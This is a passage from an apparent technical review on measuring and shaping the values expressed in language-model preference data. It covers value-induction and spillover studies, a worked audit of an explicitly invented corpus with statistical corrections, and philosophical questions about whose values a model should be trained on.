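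That is partly because, if two sets of a model's answers correlate at 0.36 with each other, neither can be expected to correlate above about 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with any survey, even if the model's underlying tendencies match the country perfectly. An evaluation should therefore report both correlations. It should also ask each question in several wordings and with the answer options in different orders, because a gap between countries that disappears under a new format isn't worth correcting with new training data.

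### Training on examples of one value

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested how a model changes when its preference data consistently favors a particular value. They combined HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and had a language model name the values in every reply, using the same instructions as Huang and colleagues. Then they built a dataset for each of 15 values, from empathy to violence.

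A comparison qualified if exactly one of its two replies expressed the value. If that reply was the rejected one, the researchers swapped the labels so that training always rewarded the value. Counting the swaps also shows, pair by pair, which values the original data rewarded. The shares in *Value Imprint* could not show this. The table gives six of the 15 values.

| Value | Comparisons where one reply expresses it | How often that reply was originally preferred |
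|---|---|---|
| Legality | 8,543 | 52% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 51% |
| Empathy | 66,509 | 47% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 38% |
| Violence | 637 | 36% |

Most of these values barely affected which reply won, and replies labeled honest lost slightly more often than they won. This may be because the label often went to replies that admitted they could not help, rather than because annotators disliked honesty. The figures also don't account for reply length or labeling errors.

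Some of those errors were frequent. Three people judged 100 replies for each value, and the target value was counted as present if any of them noticed it. Even by this lenient standard, the labels were right 99% of the time for violence but only 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that people take empathy for granted in a chatbot and only notice an unusual amount.

The researchers applied the value datasets to eight open models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to make preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. They also tried instructing the models to express the value, and combining the two methods. All models replied to 6,360 requests about political issues. The table shows the percentage of replies that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values, for four of the models. Base models have had no instruction training.

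| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Mistral base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |

For the finished models, training alone made little difference, and nearly all of the effect came from the instruction. The study's main results come from combining the two, so a change in OLMo 2 Instruct after "inducing" a value is mostly evidence of what happens when someone asks the model to express that value. The base models provide better evidence of the effect of data.

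### Effects on other values and on safety

Models rewarded for expressing one value often expressed others too. Those trained and instructed to express creativity also expressed innovation, and those targeted at justice also expressed fairness. Many of these pairs are near-synonyms, so the labelling model may have applied both labels to the same sentence. Empathy was among the most common values for most targets, even for deception in the base models, so it looks more like a general tendency of the models than an effect of any one dataset.

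Training towards any of the target values made models express more empathy and validate users more. Models trained towards empathy, honesty or legality refused more harmful requests, while those trained towards violence or deception refused fewer. Training towards creativity, which seems harmless, lowered refusals even more than training towards violence or deception. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

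Swapped labels could cause some of these effects. In about half of the creativity comparisons, the preferred reply is one that the original annotators had rejected, perhaps because it was harmful or wrong. A control model trained on the same number of random comparisons, half of them swapped, would show how much of the loss of refusals comes from creativity itself.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, designed a cleaner test. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, after removing duplicates and anything too vague to test in a single exchange. They first trained four base models on instruction data from which they had removed every example that touched on these values. They then trained each model separately on 49 of the values, with 4,000 comparisons per value and no comparison used twice.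 The other 17 values had too few examples in the six preference datasets they searched. In a second method, they trained on model-written instruction data for each value.

To measure spillover, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be how often a model acts on some other value before training, and a′ how often it does afterwards. The spillover, G, is:

- (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the value gained ground
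- (a′ − a) / a if it lost ground

For example, if a model sided with privacy in 60% of its scenarios and training on honesty raised that to 80%, G would be 0.5, because training closed half of the gap between 60% and 100%. A fall to 30% would give −0.5.

Training consistently strengthened the targeted values. Liu and colleagues then asked whether they could have predicted its effects on the other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the measured spillover (rank correlation 0.05). Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted it much better (0.45). This result held across different models and both training methods, so it is stronger evidence than Zeng and Mai's single training runs, but it leaves most of the spillover unexplained.

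The weak result for descriptions probably doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that words with similar meanings rose together, because Liu and colleagues removed duplicates from their list. Merging values like "creativity" and "innovation" into one entry leaves fewer obvious relationships for a description to reveal.

Liu and colleagues tested whether existing taxonomies group together values whose training has similar effects. Their score is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a grouping beats random groups of the same sizes. The categories from *Values in the Wild* scored 0.95, little better than chance. LitmusValues, whose 16 categories draw on theories of human values, scored 1.62, and a new grouping based on the model's internal activity scored 2.61. Categories that describe conversations well may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens when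 a developer adds more examples of one category to the training data.

### Does spillover follow Schwartz's circle?

If spillover followed Schwartz's circle, training a model to favour tradition should also strengthen conformity and security and weaken self-direction and stimulation. No published study appears to have tested this. The value lists in both training studies consist mostly of qualities people want in an assistant, and nothing in them corresponds closely to power, hedonism or tradition. Arora and colleagues found that creativity lowered refusals while legality raised them, which resembles the contrast the circle would predict between self-direction and conformity. But refusing a harmful request is a poor measure of conformity, and a single contrast is weak evidence. LitmusValues can't test the prediction either, because its categories don't specify which values should conflict.

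Two studies of models' internal activity provide related evidence. *Steering Geometry* (2026) examined steering vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen to push its answers towards a value. Vectors for compatible values were similar, and those for conflicting values had low or negative similarity. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared how models express a value by default with how they express it on request. The features common to both reproduced the circle of values, but the differences between them did not. Models could have learned this arrangement from how people write about values, and the arrangement might not predict the effects of training.

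A straightforward, direct test would be to train a separate copy of a model on the same number of comparisons for each of Schwartz's ten values, then measure all ten values in every copy. The results could be analysed as in *Value Faces* (2026), which studied people. When researchers rated the values that people showed in conversations, correlations between values fell steadily with distance on Schwartz's circle, from 0.26 for neighbouring values to −0.17 for opposite ones. If the circle applies to training, spillover to the other values should show the same decline.

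Spillover between two values, unlike a correlation, needn't be equal in both directions. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that the effect of training on one value and testing another correlates only moderately (roughly 0.6) with the effect of doing the reverse. Until someone tests this, a developer who rewards family duty in dilemmas like the bakery one can't know whether the model will become less supportive of independence without measuring both values before and after training.

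## A worked example of taxonomy design and dataset audit

Before training a model, a developer can check which values the data rewards. This example uses an invented corpus of 20,000 preference pairs, with 12,000 in English and 2,000 each in Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese and Swahili. Many of the requests are family dilemmas like the bakery one. All figures for the corpus are invented and don't describe real speakers of these languages.

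### Deciding what the model should do when people disagree

The developer first decides how the model should handle disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model follows whatever perspective someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

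| Aim | In the bakery dilemma | Level of analysis | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show several reasonable views (Overton) | Makes the case for the job, for the bakery and for a compromise | Individual: which positions people hold or accept | Varied people, with extra recruits from small communities |
| Adapt to a person (steerable) | Advises someone who puts family first differently from someone who puts independence first | Individual: how one person's answers fit together | The same people, many times |
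| Match a population (distributional) | Recommends the bakery as often as that population would | Population: the share of people who give each answer | A random sample, with everyone answering the same questions |

The three aims also need different sample sizes. If 5% of a community holds a view, 59 randomly chosen people give a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds it. Estimating the share of people who hold a view to within five percentage points can take 385 people. For steering, the number of answers per person matters more than the number of people. The reliability formula for country averages applies, with answers in place of respondents. If 20% of the variance lies between people, a reliability of 0.8 takes 16 answers from each person.

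The developer also has to choose whose answers count. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how a model can match a population's overall answers perfectly and still make large errors about the groups within it. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall figure of 50%.

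Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model that presents every view can create false balance, and that one that matches a population will repeat its common harmful opinions. The developer in this example wants the model to show several reasonable views on family dilemmas. This requires labels at the individual level, because individuals hold views. It also makes the direction of the data important, because training that regularly penalises a reasonable view could remove it from the model's replies.

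### One entry in full

The developer's taxonomy has an entry for family duty.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | Treating the needs and wishes of parents and other relatives as a claim on oneself, even at some cost |
| Level | Individual. Describes a reply or a person. Do not infer it from a country's score |
| Signs for | Gives relatives' needs weight in the decision; recommends supporting them, consulting them or living near them |
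| Signs against | Tells the user that they owe their family nothing; treats relatives' wishes as irrelevant |
| Do not label | Replies that only mention relatives; help for strangers; obedience to an employer or the law |
| Local expressions | Paying a sibling's school fees (Swahili); tending the family grave (Japanese); having parents move in (Hindi); weekly lunch with grandparents (Portuguese); arranging a carer (English) |
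| Nearest values | Benevolence, if the reply appeals to affection without obligation; conformity, if it appeals to what others will think |
| Conflicting values | Usually independence, sometimes achievement. A reply may express both sides |

The taxonomy includes exclusions and nearest values because annotators mostly confuse neighbouring values. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), a study of political texts, gave its models 19 value definitions, 25 practical guidelines and 14 contrasts between similar values, such as personal and societal security.

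The local expressions here are also invented. A real developer should collect them from speakers of each language. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) found that students in different countries gave different examples of the same value. Annotators should then accept every example in every language, because counting school fees only in Swahili would build a stereotype into the labels.

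The entry separates signs for a value from signs against it because a text that rejects a value can still count as expressing it. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), annotators counted "I never went to church" as an expression of tradition and recorded stance in a separate task. Parappan and Henao had a score for texts that contradict a value but kept only the labels for texts that support it, so their final data can't distinguish opposition from absence. The invented developer records support, opposition or neither, and the counts below include only support.

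Even careful definitions leave a lot of disagreement over labels. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tells annotators not to label advice as stimulation just because it involves trying something new. After several rounds of refining the definitions in this way, agreement between people and the labelling model reached a kappa of about 0.6. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, two people independently chose the main Schwartz value of each of 1,000 Russian texts and agreed on 62%. The same study reports that 95% of the models' labels had human support, but support from one of the two people was enough to count.

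### Counting direction

Suppose for now that every label is correct. The table shows in how many pairs each answer supports family duty. A pair is one-sided if only one of its answers supports family duty. The win rate is the share of one-sided pairs in which annotators chose the supporting answer.

| Language | Only chosen | Only rejected | Both | Neither | Share of answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
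| English | 270 | 630 | 900 | 10,200 | 11.25% | 30% |
| Hindi | 93 | 57 | 150 | 1,700 | 11.25% | 62% |
| Japanese | 75 | 75 | 150 | 1,700 | 11.25% | 50% |
| Portuguese | 72 | 78 | 150 | 1,700 | 11.25% | 48% |
| Swahili | 90 | 60 | 150 | 1,700 | 11.25% | 60% |
| All | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 17,000 | 11.25% | 40% |

The corpus has 40,000 answers, so the calculations for the last row are:

share of answers = (600 + 900 + 2 × 1,500) / 40,000 = 11.25%

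win rate = 600 / (600 + 900) = 40%

Family duty is equally common in every language, but the corpus as a whole penalises it, almost entirely because of the English pairs.

The 40% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. McNemar's test, which also uses only the one-sided pairs, gives (900 − 600)² / 1,500 = 60, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses tests of this type to check whether models fail to answer a question more often in Chinese or in English. The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If a few annotators judged hundreds of pairs each, the developer should resample annotators instead of pairs, which will probably widen the margin.

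As in other preference data, the low win rate could come from length or clarity rather than a dislike of family duty. Yao and colleagues warn that people may even choose the reply that fits their own values less well. The English requests may also involve abusive parents more often, in which case the gap between languages is weak evidence about culture. The developer could check for both problems by writing pairs of replies that differ only in family duty, translating them, and showing the same pairs to annotators in all five languages.

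### Correcting for classifier errors

With 40,000 answers, the developer will probably want a classifier to do most of the labelling. Its sensitivity for a value is the share of answers with that value to which it gives the value's label, and its specificity is the share of answers without the value to which it does not give that label.

Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.97, and a rarer value, such as humility, appears in 3% of 40,000 answers. The classifier finds 1,056 of the 1,200 answers that express humility, but it also mislabels 3% of the other 38,800, which adds 1,164 false positives. It therefore reports humility in 2,220 answers, or 5.55%, and more than half of those labels are wrong.

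In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen gave a correction for medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that judge text:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For humility, this is (0.0555 − 0.03) / 0.85 = 0.03. The numerator subtracts the rate of false alarms that would occur if no answer expressed the value. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the probability that the classifier flags an answer that expresses the value minus the probability that it flags one that doesn't.

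With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true share is below 20% and too low when it is above. The relative error is largest for rare values. The classifier overstates a true share of 3% by 85%, but a share of 11.25% by about 12%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false alarms dominate the error for rare categories. It adds that the correction is inaccurate if the error rates come from texts that are easier or harder to label than the rest.

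The correction needs hand-labelled examples and can be nearly useless if there are only a few. The margins in the table use Lee and colleagues' variance formula without their adjustment for small samples.

| Hand-labelled answers with humility | Without humility | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 3% ± 2.7 points |
| 20 | 380 | 3% ± 2.0 points |
| 200 | 1,800 | 3% ± 1.0 point |

For a rare value, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so most of the hand labelling should go to answers without the value. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot first and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labelling.

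*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its classifier had almost the same error rates, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The specificity came from 94 pairs of comments, three of which the classifier got wrong. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%, so the study was right to include this uncertainty in its intervals.

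Each language needs its own correction. Suppose humility appears in 4% of English answers and 3% of Swahili ones, and the classifier's specificity is 0.98 in English but 0.96 in Swahili. The raw figures are then 5.4% for English and 6.5% for Swahili. Correcting both with the average specificity of 0.97 gives 2.9% and 4.1%, so Swahili still wrongly ranks first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data, where a shared correction made the more accurate of two models look clearly worse. The paper recommends checking J separately for each model, and it makes sense to do the same for each language.

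Classifier errors also pull the win rate towards 50%. With the same error rates and independent errors, the classifier would find family duty only in the chosen answer in about 1,168 pairs and only in the rejected answer in about 1,423. The win rate would be 45% instead of 40%, mainly because of false alarms among the 17,000 pairs where neither answer expresses the value. The gap between the two counts would shrink from 300 to 255, and dividing by J would recover the true gap (255 / 0.85 = 300). This correction works only if the classifier is equally accurate on chosen and rejected answers, so the hand-labelled set should include enough of both to check.

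### Testing the labels across languages

Even hand labels may work differently across languages. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item works differently in two groups even when their overall scores are the same. A test for DIF, like a test of measurement invariance, can reveal an item that does not fit the pattern of the others.

To run one, the developer turns the signs for family duty into a checklist of six. Annotators tick the signs in every answer that supports the value, so the signs become the items, the answers take the place of respondents, and the languages are the groups. Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010), in *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*, describe the usual regression:

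ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃gθ

- p is the probability that an annotator ticks the sign.
- θ is the number of signs ticked in the answer.
- g is 0 for English and 1 for the other language.

If β₂ differs from zero, the sign is more common in one language than in the other among answers with the same total. If β₃ differs from zero, the size of that gap depends on the total. An older method, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, isn't designed to detect gaps that vary with the total, according to *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993).

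If annotators tick the sign "recommends sending money to relatives" in 30% of English answers with a total of three, and β₂ for Swahili is 0.9, the odds of a tick are about 2.5 times as high for Swahili answers with the same total, which raises the probability to 51%. Several studies that Scott and colleagues reviewed treated a coefficient above 0.64 as large enough to matter. Comparing answers with the same total allows for the possibility that Swahili answers express more family duty in general, which is why a difference in how often the sign occurs is not by itself DIF.

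Scott and colleagues recommend at least 200 respondents per group, so the 450 answers that express family duty in each of the smaller languages are enough. But the checklist is short, and the coefficients for its six signs add up to roughly zero, so one faulty sign makes the others look faulty in the opposite direction. A real shift of 0.9 in one sign could show up as about +0.75 for that sign and −0.15 for each of the others. Published thresholds for DIF differ widely. One rule calls DIF moderate when language explains an extra 3.5% of the variance, and another when it explains an extra 13%, so the developer should pick a rule before seeing the results.

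DIF in the money sign could arise because Swahili-speaking users ask about money more often, because the translated checklist describes the sign more broadly, or because the Swahili annotators apply it more readily. Having bilingual annotators label the same answers in both languages would help separate these causes. If the texts themselves differ, the sign can stay on the checklist, but the developer shouldn't compare average totals across languages.

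Value labels probably won't translate perfectly, since even maths problems don't. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 language models the same 250 problems in 11 languages. On average, the problems' difficulty rankings in any two languages correlated at only about 0.5. Some problems kept nearly the same rank everywhere, while others moved through almost the whole ranking. They used the most stable quarter of the problems as anchors to put the languages on a common scale before testing the rest. A quarter of six signs would give a developer only one or two anchors, which is a good reason to write a longer checklist.

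### Relabelling under a second taxonomy

A conclusion that depends on one list of values may be a product of that list. To find out, the developer has annotators label the corpus again with Schwartz's ten values. They work from the texts without seeing the old labels, since converting one set of labels into the other would carry over its mistakes. Schwartz has no category for family duty, so the 1,500 one-sided pairs split up:

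| Schwartz label of the family-duty answer | One-sided pairs | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |
| Benevolence | 500 | 280 | 56% |

The conclusion that the corpus penalises family duty needs revising, because annotators usually rejected replies that appealed to obedience ("your father expects it") but slightly favoured those that appealed to care ("your father needs help"). A model trained on these pairs might still recommend helping parents but stop presenting that help as something children owe. The developer should probably split the entry in two.

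Suppose independence wins 58% of its one-sided pairs under the developer's list, and self-direction wins 57% under Schwartz's. The conclusion holds under both lists, but the two definitions are so similar that the agreement adds little evidence. Categories derived from the answers themselves would be a harder test.

Some labels would change even if the taxonomy stayed the same. If two annotators agree only 62% of the time, as they did on the Russian texts, a new team using the old list would change more than a third of the labels. The developer should first have a new team relabel a sample with the old list, to estimate how much change comes from annotators alone.

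Another check takes less work: keep the labels and vary how the analysis combines them. Jian and colleagues gave each value dimension in their survey equal weight, because some had many more questions than others. Their main conclusions held when they instead weighted each question equally, and when they left out one dimension at a time. An auditor who claims that a corpus favours openness to change over conservation could likewise vary the weights of the categories in each group and leave out one category at a time.

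### How to weight languages, countries and persons

Family duty has an overall win rate of 40% in the corpus. If each language counts equally, its average win rate is (30 + 62 + 50 + 48 + 60) / 5 = 50%, and the penalty disappears. Both figures are correct, and collecting more data would not show which one the developer should use.

An equally weighted average also depends on how the groups are divided, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. If the developer split English into American, British and Indian English, each with a win rate of 30%, the average over the seven groups would be 44%, even though no annotator had changed their mind.

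The same choice arises between countries and people. Counting countries equally gives each person in a country of one million a thousand times the weight of a person in a country of one billion, while counting people equally means a few large populations can outvote every small culture. Wu and Bodhwani accept that different purposes justify different weights. Population shares suit an estimate of how common a view is, while protecting minorities may require other weights. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports Baum's argument that designers who choose such a rule necessarily make a moral choice.

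They can't base the choice on predictive accuracy. In *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), weighting groups equally gave the best overall predictions of people's answers, apparently because the model's estimates were worse for the groups with larger population weights, so giving those groups less weight reduced the total error. How well the model estimates a group's answers has no bearing on how much say its members should have.

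### From what people value to what a model should be taught

Even if the developer had settled the weights and found that most people in every community value family duty, it would still be an open question whether a model ought to teach it. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) applies David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be done. Spizzirri also claims that no amount of behavioural data can settle why people chose as they did, which is too strong, because people can explain their choices. Hume's argument still holds, though, because even a fully understood motive may be a bad one.

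Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares these truths to theorems, which both humans and machines can prove. On this view, an AI that had found the moral truth would depart from a list of human values only where the list was mistaken, and the 40% would be weak evidence at best. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that finding the true theory wouldn't be enough, because reasonable people would still disagree and building one doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He therefore looks for principles that people could regard as fair despite their disagreement, and discusses three ways to find them.

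In an **overlapping consensus**, people accept the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are the leading example. Rights against violence have wide support, so a model could refuse to help a father lock up his child, but those rights don't settle who should run the bakery. Rights to goods and services offer more guidance but have less support.

In John Rawls's thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the father or the child would have reason to want a model that explains both sides and leaves the decision to the family. The weakness is that people will imagine different choices behind the veil, and nobody has actually agreed to any of them.

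**Social choice.** Developers could combine people's actual views by a fair rule, but voting can produce cycles. Suppose three equally large groups rank the options in the bakery dilemma as follows:

- job, bakery, hired manager
- bakery, hired manager, job
- hired manager, job, bakery

Two-thirds prefer the job to the bakery, two-thirds prefer the bakery to a manager, and two-thirds prefer a manager to the job, so every option loses to another. Gabriel thinks discussing and voting on general principles is more promising than adding up preferences case by case, because it can give those principles legitimacy. Someone still has to decide who votes, and Gabriel asks whether that should be individuals or states.

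*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests treating ethical principles as the voters that rank a model's answers. People could choose the principles in an earlier vote, but that would leave open who takes part in that vote. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling object to the popular standard that models should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that it has the wrong kind of justification and gives too little guidance when several parties have a stake. In the bakery example, a reply that helps the child may well harm the father.

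Spizzirri doubts that any fixed set of values is adequate, partly because of Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A system that weighs them anyway is making an arbitrary choice, so Spizzirri wants specifications that stay open to revision. Gabriel is also cautious, because earlier societies accepted serious injustices and present ones may be doing the same. But a developer who can revise the values at any time can also change them to suit itself. Publishing each version with the reasons for it would at least let outsiders notice such changes.

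The hypothetical developer aimed to show several reasonable views, and the case for doing so has to rest on arguments like these, not on the win rates.
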